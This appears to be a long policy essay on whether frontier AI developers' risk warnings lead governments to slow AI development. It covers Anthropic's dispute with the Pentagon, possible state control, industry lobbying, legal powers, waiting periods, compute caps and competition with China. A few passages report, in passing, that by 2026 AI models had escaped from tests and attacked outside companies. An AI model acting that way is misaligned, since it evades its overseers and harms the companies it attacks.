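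A developer planning to campaign for a slowdown would want to know which of Anthropic's statements provoked the punishment. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after it refused the contract terms. Judge Lin blamed the publicity instead. The private negotiations had stayed respectful, and Hegseth made his threats only after the dispute reached the press. Either way, the argument was about military uses of AI, not about how fast the technology was advancing.

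The two subjects overlap. The government's file on the case included a long essay on the dangers of AI that Amodei had published in January. In a leaked memo, he told employees that the Pentagon disliked the company partly because it supported AI regulation. He later apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

Anthropic's most alarming safety disclosure seems to have improved its relations with the government. Amodei had what the company called productive talks with senior White House officials ten days after it announced Mythos and seven weeks after Trump's ban. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about Mythos and the financial system helped reopen communication. The improvement had limits, since officials still forced the company to withdraw two models in June.

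The designation did not cripple the company either. Anthropic had feared losing several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them. But Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reports that Anthropic's revenue later passed $30 billion. The March injunction had limited the damage, and a smaller developer might not have been able to wait even a month for a court to act. Employees of other AI companies also warned Judge Lin that such punishment would discourage experts from discussing the risks openly.

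### Control without a slowdown

Officials who believe a developer's warning may conclude that the technology is too important to leave to private companies. They could then take control of it and keep developing it at the same speed, or faster.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent. After the Second World War, many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb campaigned for civilian and international control. Congress gave them a civilian agency in 1946, but also made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material and imposed strict secrecy. The US stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

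The administration took some steps in this direction in 2026. On June 5, three days after Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models, the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. It required agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company could disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told Just Security that the memorandum showed "conflicting impulses," in that the government wanted as much commercial AI as possible but feared the limits suppliers might build into it.

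The government could directly weaken a slowdown by telling a developer that it had no right to refuse the military a new model on safety grounds. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, if carried out, would have had the same effect, since its purpose was to remove two safety restrictions.

The Internet Governance Project thinks Anthropic's own assessment of the risks encourages Washington to treat AI as a weapon in its competition with China. It compares this to the government's long effort, beginning in the 1970s, to keep strong encryption from civilians and preserve its ability to spy. The comparison supports the fear of state control, but that effort eventually failed, and almost every phone now has strong encryption.

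Discretionary control can also depend on a few individuals. In June, Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies under few published rules. Bessent and the national cyber director were in conflict over the response to AI, and several technical advisers had left or were about to leave. If a developer persuaded one official to act carefully, that official could be gone a few months later.

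None of these measures was nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its technology. That step is now conceivable in the United States, where the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A full takeover of a frontier developer would probably need an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

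State control might still make a slowdown easier later. A government with its own tests and inspectors could delay every developer if it changed its mind, and one that owned the leading project would not have to worry about domestic competitors. But it would probably use that power to slow down only if its leaders feared the technology more than they feared losing it to a rival, and the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect that.

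### Telling rivals what the technology is worth

When a company warns that its model is dangerous, it also tells competitors and foreign governments that such a model is possible and powerful. They may respond by trying to build one.

Warning a government about a dangerous technology can prompt it to develop that technology. In August 1939, Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter that helped to start the research that became the American atomic bomb project. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted much of the letter, feared that Germany would build a bomb, but in 1945 he was petitioning to limit the use of the American one. Secrecy can also draw attention to a technology. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project.

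Warnings about AI have also helped create AI companies. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." They helped found OpenAI that December. Several of its employees later left, partly over safety, and started Anthropic. Both groups thought a more careful developer would make the world safer, but their companies also added competitors to the race.

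The evidence from Mythos is weaker. OpenAI soon had a model of similar ability, but had probably started training it before Anthropic's announcement. China has had a national plan to lead the world in AI since 2017, so its government already knew the technology was valuable.

Allied governments talked more urgently about building their own models only after Washington cut off their access to Anthropic's. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight," according to Just Security. Canada and several European countries had been trying to reduce their reliance on American technology before the cutoff. The subject was a prominent concern at the June summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, although Axios noted that leaders knew they couldn't rely only on homegrown models.

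Before the cutoff, the allies had mostly responded to Mythos by using it. If the cutoff leads to more national AI projects, the warning will have contributed indirectly, by making officials more willing to impose the controls. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the cutoff had also undermined the administration's program for selling American AI abroad. A rule that restricted models equally at home and abroad would give allies less reason to feel singled out.

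A developer can reduce this risk by publishing what its model can do without explaining how it built the model. But for competitors that already have the chips and researchers they need, knowing that a capability is achievable may be the most useful information. The disclosure helps them less if they already expected the result, as OpenAI probably did with Mythos.

### Mobilizing the opposition

A slowdown would impose large, immediate costs on a few companies and their investors, while its benefits would be spread across everyone. Those companies would have strong reasons to organize against it, and many have the money to do so.

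Leading the Future, the political group that Brockman helped fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its other main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta put tens of millions more into separate groups for state elections. Anthropic donated $20 million to the other side, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future alone had raised.

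The industry's allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a federal ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and some Republicans later failed to attach one to the annual defense bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. An executive order cannot override a state law, so the administration kept asking Congress to pass a federal law that could. Axios reported in June that White House staff were still pushing for it.

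Safety campaigners had reason to fear this effort, because developers would have fewer duties than before the campaign began if a federal law canceled the states' transparency rules and put nothing equally strict in their place.

Some of this opposition had causes other than Anthropic. States had also passed laws on deepfakes, hiring and discrimination, and companies disliked following many different rules. Some opponents wanted AI regulation but did not trust the developers to write it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) criticized Trump for rejecting regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

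The November elections suggest that the opposition was less powerful than its budget implied. According to Transformer's analysis, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those in favor of safety did well. AI seemed to decide few races, so the results do not prove that voters wanted a slowdown, but they weaken the threat that legislators who support one will lose office. The industry's money could still matter in 2027, when companies will lobby on the details of bills that few voters follow.

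### Wearing out belief

People may stop listening to a developer that keeps predicting disaster if no disaster comes. The Internet Governance Project made this argument when Anthropic called in June for the option of a pause. It noted that humanity had survived the three years since the 2023 pause letter, and that unemployment was only 4.3 percent despite predictions that AI would eliminate human jobs.

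How much a year without visible harm should weaken a warning depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that the danger is high. In the first case below, they see a 50 percent chance of visible harm in any year if the danger is high and a 10 percent chance if it is low. In the second, the chances are 10 and 5 percent.

| Quiet years since the warning | Belief if the warning predicted harm soon | Belief if the warning predicted rare or distant harm |
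|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Officials who would impose a slowdown at a probability of one-third would stop believing the first warning after two quiet years, but would still believe the second after three. Amodei's September warning, which looked only 6 to 12 months ahead, is closer to the first. It creates more urgency now, but he will lose more credibility if nothing happens by the following September.

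People may not make this distinction. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal, probably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. Tornado warnings are much more frequent than warnings about AI, though, and residents find out within an hour whether a warning was right.

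Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Governments and companies spent heavily to fix computers before the year 2000, and when few of them failed, many people decided the problem had never been serious. If a slowdown prevented an AI disaster, critics could make the same argument against renewing it.

In 2026, belief in the danger grew. Officials took Mythos seriously even though OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 had met with suspicion seven years earlier. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere then gave the warnings some visible support. A developer can protect its credibility by saying in advance what it expects to happen, by when, and what would show that it was wrong.

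### A rule that does the wrong thing

Congress could also respond with a law that fails to address the danger. Its costs might fall mainly on small companies, as those of the 1906 meatpacking law did, while the largest developers kept training models at the same speed.

Europe's 2018 privacy law shows how quickly regulation can harm competition in technology. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 percent in the first week after the law took effect. The market for those suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect faded by the end of that year but lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

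A broad rule could also stop the research that a slowdown is meant to allow. The American pause on dangerous virus experiments in 2014 initially halted work on infecting mice with MERS, a deadly respiratory disease, although scientists needed such mice to test treatments. Officials later exempted that work. An AI law that limited work on powerful models could similarly stop researchers from training a model to deceive so they can learn to detect deception. The June directive that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models made no exception for those working on safety.

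Congress could avoid most of these problems by limiting only the largest training runs and letting researchers keep studying existing models. But an exemption for safety research would need an outside check, because many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, and developers could relabel ordinary work as safety research.

### Could a successful pause make things worse?

Some critics think even a carefully written pause would increase the danger. They developed this argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable public model.

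Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. During a pause, they could test only on models that already exist, and might spend the time on theories that prove irrelevant to later systems. Critics of a pause cite the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and produced theoretical work that now looks mostly unhelpful.

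The objection that safety researchers need more capable models to study was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Critics could then say that GPT-4 already behaved fairly well, so researchers had little left to learn from it. By 2026 models had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies, and developers still could not reliably prevent this. Researchers could spend a year studying those failures without a more capable model. The objection would become stronger again in a long pause, once they had learned what they could from the old models.

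The critics also fear a hardware overhang, in which better chips accumulate during a pause and let developers make a sudden leap when it ends. That would leave less time to notice and fix problems. The critics estimated that computing power per dollar had doubled every 2.5 years, which allows a rough estimate of the overhang's size.

| Length of pause | Computing power per dollar at the end, compared with the start |
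|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times |
| 10 years | 16 times |

By this estimate, the overhang from a short pause is small. Chipmakers might also invest less if their largest customers stopped training new models, which would shrink the overhang further. But developers would keep finding more efficient training methods, which would add to the leap in capabilities after the pause. A government could reduce the danger by raising the limit on the size of training runs in steps instead of lifting it all at once.

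Pauses tend to last longer than planned. The 2012 halt to bird flu experiments was meant to last 60 days and lasted a year. If a six-month AI pause overran by the same proportion, it would last three years, and computing power per dollar would be 2.3 times higher by the end. When the pause ended could also depend on politics. The critics expected a culture war over lifting it, in which few people would pay attention to the state of safety research.

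Another part of the argument is that research would move to people who care less about safety. Some developers would train models illegally, and some researchers would leave for companies in countries without a pause. Large training runs are hard to move quickly because they need so many chips and so much electricity, which is a reason to prefer a short pause to a long one. How much work foreign competitors would take over depends largely on how far behind they are.

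Finally, a worldwide pause would need powerful enforcement. The Internet Governance Project thinks governments would not trust one another enough to agree to a pause, and that it would require systematic surveillance of computing around the world. Some critics fear that an authority strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. That objection is reasonable against an indefinite global ban that covers ordinary computers, but much weaker against a law that limits a few companies' largest data centers for a fixed time, because such a law would need inspectors at only a small number of sites.

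### Which dangers have the most evidence?

This ranking is a judgment about how strong the evidence is for each harm, not how bad the harm would be. Harms rank first if they have already happened in AI and officials or opponents plausibly caused them in response to developers' warnings or requests.

| Rank | Risk | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials take more control without slowing development | The reviews and controls of mid-2026 followed Mythos closely |
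| 2 | Opponents organize | They raised well over $100 million, though the elections went badly for them |
| 3 | The government punishes the company | It happened to Anthropic, but over military uses of AI |
| 4 | A bad rule favors large firms or blocks safety research | Other industries provide good evidence, and AI provides early signs |
| 5 | Rivals and foreign governments speed up | History supports it, but the allies' reaction in 2026 was mainly to losing access |
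| 6 | A pause itself increases the danger | The reasoning is plausible for long pauses, but nobody has tried one in AI |
| 7 | Repeated warnings wear out belief | Officials and the public grew more worried in 2026, not less |

Acceleration and nationalization could do far more damage than a campaign group or a lost contract, and would be much harder to reverse. A developer should therefore take these risks seriously even if the evidence for them is weaker, particularly when deciding how much to reveal about a model's military value.

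## Would the resulting rules slow every developer?

A government that has decided to slow AI still has to meet the last three of the five conditions. It needs the legal power to act, and its rule must bind every developer and delay them.

### What a president could order without Congress

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could require American companies to slow down with almost no preparation, though some versions might need Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, is more doubtful about the government's legal power. Its survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, examined whether existing laws could support a full licensing system for AI and concluded that the short answer is no.

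Export controls are the only power officials have used to make a company withdraw a frontier model, which they did through the June directive to Anthropic. The Commerce Department could send the same directive to every American developer. Since companies cannot easily check their users' nationality, that could delay releases across the industry until a court ruled. But export law controls who may receive a technology, not whether an American company may build it, so a developer could keep training its next model with American staff. According to LawAI, the rules also generally exempt software that its owner has published without restrictions, so a developer might escape them by letting anyone download its model.

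Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. Three justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive can claim a power of vast economic importance.

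A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project proposal thought this reasoning would also defeat an attempt to slow AI, because no president has used the act to set the pace of a technology. That may go too far, since the act expressly lets the president block transactions. An order that kept foreigners from buying access to a model or investing in a training run would have a stronger legal basis than a tariff. It would be much harder to apply the act to a training run that an American company carries out in the United States with American money.

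The Defense Production Act lets the president direct materials and services for national defense. LawAI describes two ways to turn it into a partial licensing system. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet certain conditions, or order developers that don't meet them to prioritize other work. Either would be more aggressive than any past use of the act. No president has used the power to allocate materials since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the act to get more masks and ventilators, not to limit what companies made. Congress also has to keep renewing the act.

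A later president could also use the act to require reports from developers, as Biden did. These reports would help the government enforce a slowdown but would not cause one.

Even a lawful order could come too late. The same commenter estimated that an agency needs 12 to 24 months to propose a rule, answer public comments and publish a final version, after which a judge could suspend it. Another reader replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress can act that quickly in an emergency, but without one, a slowdown that depends on a new regulation would probably begin well after the 6 to 12 months that Amodei thought he had in September.

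### Statutes already in force, and the bills in Congress

Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state hold back a model. California does require large developers to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have barred releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban.

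The EU's AI Act is stronger because, since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that sell there. But those companies could respond by launching elsewhere first, as Google did in 2023, when it released its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months after the United States. The Commission also cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas and selling it only to Americans.

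Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a serious proposal for emergency powers, on July 23. The bill would require any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish safety information and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The largest developers, probably about five companies, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization.

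The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

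The secretary could use this power only to stop particular models, and would need evidence against each one to slow the whole industry. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders like the one in June, but it would leave a president who wanted a general slowdown with fewer options. The bill would replace the state laws' rules on transparency, audits and incident reports as well.

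The draft SAFE AI Act, which would limit capability growth, and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would both go further. A ban would bind every American developer equally, but it would not slow any of them until one came close to the forbidden level. Companies would then have a strong incentive to argue that their next model was just below that level, so the ban's effect would depend on how superintelligence was defined and who applied the definition.

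Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a law and could push one through Congress, though the White House might resist it.

### Which rules delay anything?

The table sorts the main kinds of rule from least to most delay.

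| Kind of rule | Example | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on risks and incidents | California and New York laws | Nothing |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act | Nothing, unless a bad result can stop a model |
| Review before release | The voluntary review in Trump's June order | Release, by weeks |
| Power to block a model | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act | One model, for up to 90 days before renewal |
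| Wait before internal use | Amodei's proposed speed limit | A new model's help with building the next one |
| Cap on computing power for research | A limit of 15 percent of each company's total | All research on more capable models |
| Ban on training | A temporary moratorium | All frontier training, for as long as it lasts |

Rules that only delay release have a large loophole, because a developer can use a model awaiting approval to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for its successor, as OpenAI was free to do with GPT-5.6. Longer reviews would also leave the public knowing less about the systems the developer was using. Lost sales might eventually reduce a developer's training budget, but one with large existing sales or patient investors could absorb the loss.

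Anthropic's requests moved toward closing this gap during 2026. In June, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) listed several ways for an agency to block or deter the deployment of a dangerous model, such as forbidding a developer to deploy further models until it had corrected a violation. The list did not include stopping a training run. In November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and use as well.

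Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supported that power but thought it would lead to contested decisions, because nobody can yet reliably measure a model's risk. A fixed limit on waiting times or computing power avoids some of those disputes. It is also harder to use against a company that officials dislike, since it is the same for everyone.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

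Amodei's waiting period restricts internal use directly. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could make the wait much longer. Researchers could still work on the next model themselves, with help from older models.

Suppose a developer builds a new generation every 180 days and cannot start on the next one without the newest model's help. A wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, would lengthen the cycle to 255 days and reduce the developer's output from about two generations a year to about 1.4. Each cycle would add another 75 days to the total delay.

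A lot of work would continue during the wait. If that work went at a fraction *f* of its normal speed, the developer would lose only 75 × (1 − *f*) days per generation.

| Speed of work during the 75-day wait | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops | 255 | 1.4 |
| Half the normal speed | 218 | 1.7 |
| 80 percent of normal speed | 195 | 1.9 |
| Normal speed | 180 | 2.0 |

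A company could raise *f* by using the wait to prepare data, build computer clusters or run experiments designed with the old model, and by leaving the tasks that most need the new model until later. If it worked at 80 percent of normal speed during the wait, it would lose only 15 days per generation.

Lifland's estimates suggest that this overlap matters a great deal. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The first delay is shorter than a single 75-day wait, even though developers would probably train several better models before fully automating AI research. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they probably overstate the delay because they assume that the rule covers every small improvement.

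The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. Lifland estimated that the company's six-week delay in pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. The company can continue its research during the delay and then train a better model. As Amodei said, six weeks is a long time in a close race, but the delay does not mean AI will reach a given level six weeks later.

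A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when development is faster. If AI shortened the cycle to 60 days, a developer could build six generations a year without the rule. A 75-day wait would cut that by more than half, to 2.7, if work stopped during the wait. Work would also come closer to stopping as models did more of the research, because the developer couldn't use its newest model during the wait. The AI Futures Project, which suggested a wait of about nine months, pointed out that people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly should therefore mind such a rule less than most.

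The limit would do little to slow developers that ignored it, so a law would have to cover them all. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models one day before Anthropic announced its delay.

Developers might also get around the rule. They keep adjusting models after the main training run, and a reader of the AI Futures Project proposal asked how a regulator would decide when training had ended. A company could declare a model finished early to start the clock, then continue improving it. It could also improve its models in steps too small to count as significant, even though ten improvements of 3 percent each compound to 34 percent. A regulator could prevent the second tactic by comparing each new model with the one from 75 days earlier instead of the one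 just before it.

### Capping computing power

The waiting period does not limit computing power, which also makes research faster. METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts that share below half after accounting for the extra computing power a company would buy to keep up with faster researchers. If so, a rule about which models researchers may use would not address the larger cause.

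Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company spend at most 15 percent of its computing power on making models more capable and most of the rest on serving customers and safety research. In their example, the share a company uses for research falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, while the share it uses to serve customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid stage of AI self-improvement by about a year, which they consider too little time to solve the safety problem.

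The cap would slow research immediately, but its effect would shrink as companies added chips. A company that went from 60 percent to 15 percent would have a quarter as much computing power for research. If it doubled its chips every year, it would regain the earlier amount in two years, although it would still have less than without the rule. To keep research slow, officials would have to keep lowering the percentage or also limit the growth in chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. This result depends on the contestable assumption that better algorithms come from experiments that need more chips. If AI could improve its own software without more chips, limits on computing power would be much less effective.

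In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. The cap would have the most effect early on, and the waiting period later, when AI did more of the work.

Both require someone to monitor developers' computers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could evade almost any limit on research, including a waiting period, by running the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He wants companies to record how they use all their computing power and auditors to check the records. In a longer version of the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's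 total computing power, a developer capped at 15 percent could use 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the law allowed.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies to include. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The basic duties in the FRONTIER Act have no minimum revenue, so they would also apply to a well-funded newcomer with no revenue. A slowdown that exempted such a company could let it overtake the developers that had to comply.

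### Chinese developers and the American lead

No American rule binds a Chinese company training in China. In an older interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself. He now thinks democracies can slow down somewhat, but only as far as their lead allows.

The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers make some of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and adopting American algorithms. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so an American rule would slow them indirectly.

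A 75-day waiting period might use up a six-month American lead over China in about 20 months. If all work stopped during the wait, American developers would work 180 of every 255 days and average 71 percent of their normal speed. If Chinese developers had matched their pace before the rule and did not slow down, the gap would shrink by about 0.29 months each month. The lead would last longer if some work continued during the wait or if Chinese companies had less to copy, and it would run out sooner if they were already catching up.

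A longer lead would leave room for a longer slowdown. In the more hopeful of two scenarios that Anthropic published, the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls, restricts the copying of its models and promotes American AI abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that these steps give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that lead shrank at the same rate, it would last between three and seven years.

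Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor governments can control in closing the gap. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Tighter chip controls would also help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that people worry too much about America's few months' lead over China in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. So it could lose some of its lead while improving safety and then regain it. Parrack also doubts that the present lead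 is secure, since a spy could erase it overnight by stealing a finished model. Parrack thinks a slower pace would give companies time to protect themselves.

That argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. The advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China put all its chips into one project while American companies divided theirs. The argument also depends on a future government being willing to let developers speed up again if China came close, which might be politically difficult after years of warnings about the danger.

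It is also unclear how much a lead in AI matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If a lead of a few months makes little difference to national security, the United States can safely slow down more than Amodei thinks. But even a short period in second place could be serious if AI soon becomes powerful enough to outweigh those other strengths.

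### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit what a release rule can achieve, because users can download and run them themselves, and nobody can recall the copies. The United States could forbid American companies to release more of these models, but it could not forbid Chinese companies to do so, and people all over the world already use Chinese open models.

If the best Chinese open-weight model is six months behind the American frontier, blocking an American model's release for nine months keeps its capabilities from the public for only about six. After that, customers can get a similar model elsewhere, usually with weaker safeguards and no company watching for misuse. A release rule is therefore most useful when defenders need a few months to prepare, as they did after Mythos.

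A limit on training has more effect on open models, because it can slow the American systems that other developers imitate. But American companies would be left selling older products while foreign ones caught up, so the American companies would probably press Congress to relax the limit. Chinese developers that publish their weights would benefit from that pressure without having to lobby Congress themselves.

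### Checking compliance abroad

A slowdown longer than America's lead over China would need China's agreement, and each country would have to know that the other was complying. Checking compliance would be harder than auditing American companies, because a company cannot easily hide a large data center from its own government, but a government can help its companies hide one from another country.

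The AI Futures Project thinks an international limit would require equipment installed in data centers, such as devices that monitor traffic between chips. Countries would also have to agree on who inspects and find any large facilities that another country had not declared. If they had to start before the equipment was ready, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips temporarily, because an inspector can more easily confirm that a chip is off than determine what it is computing.

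Arms control offers some encouragement, but not about how quickly rules could take effect. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project proposal pointed out that the United States set up its agency for inspecting Soviet missile sites only in 1988, after decades of talks about weapons whose effects everyone understood. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. Governments that control parts of that chain know where many chips go and can refuse to sell more to a country that cheats.

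Measures that lengthen the American lead may make an agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual slowdown. The threat would give China a reason to accept limits, but the United States would have to offer terms under which it might eventually lose its lead.

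How much this matters depends on how much time safety research needs. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which a domestic rule might provide if the lead were long enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

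### The case against slowing down

Some opponents think even a well-designed rule would be a mistake because it would help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A slowdown would certainly hurt people at home too, by delaying medicines and other benefits that better models might bring, while the disaster it was meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

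The timing could also be wrong. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that an early pause could come before the period when extra time is most valuable, and would deprive researchers of information about when that period begins. It recommends limits that officials can tighten or loosen. Amodei's waiting period fits that advice because an agency could lengthen it. In the summer of 2026, some members of the AI Futures Project itself thought starting an aggressive slowdown at once was clearly good, while others thought it neutral or only slightly good.

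In November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it would be a blunder to stop AI development and resume later in a worse position, but he was more open to adjusting the speed of development. He complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Supporters of pacing could therefore promise benefits that no actual rule would bring, and opponents could attack rules that nobody had proposed.

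Other critics of these plans want to make AI safer without slowing its development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would set the United States back only 1 or 2 percent in the race. Those demands mostly do not include a domestic slowdown, so the estimate supports testing and security rules more than a cap on research.

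*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also suggests that regulation could reduce risk without delaying new capabilities. Its economic model divides a company's computing power among customers, safety research and research on better models. A regulator can increase safety research by moving computing power from customers, which doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, or from research on better models, which delays them. If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving enough from customers early on reduces it to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The best rule that also slowed research on better models reduced the chance by less than one further percentage point.

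On those numbers, a slowdown adds almost nothing to a large safety program. But the model assumes that more computing power reliably produces more safety knowledge, and it limits how long the regulator may delay any capability and how much service customers may lose. The comparison therefore does not rule out a much better result from a delay of several years, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe would be a strong reason to look for one.
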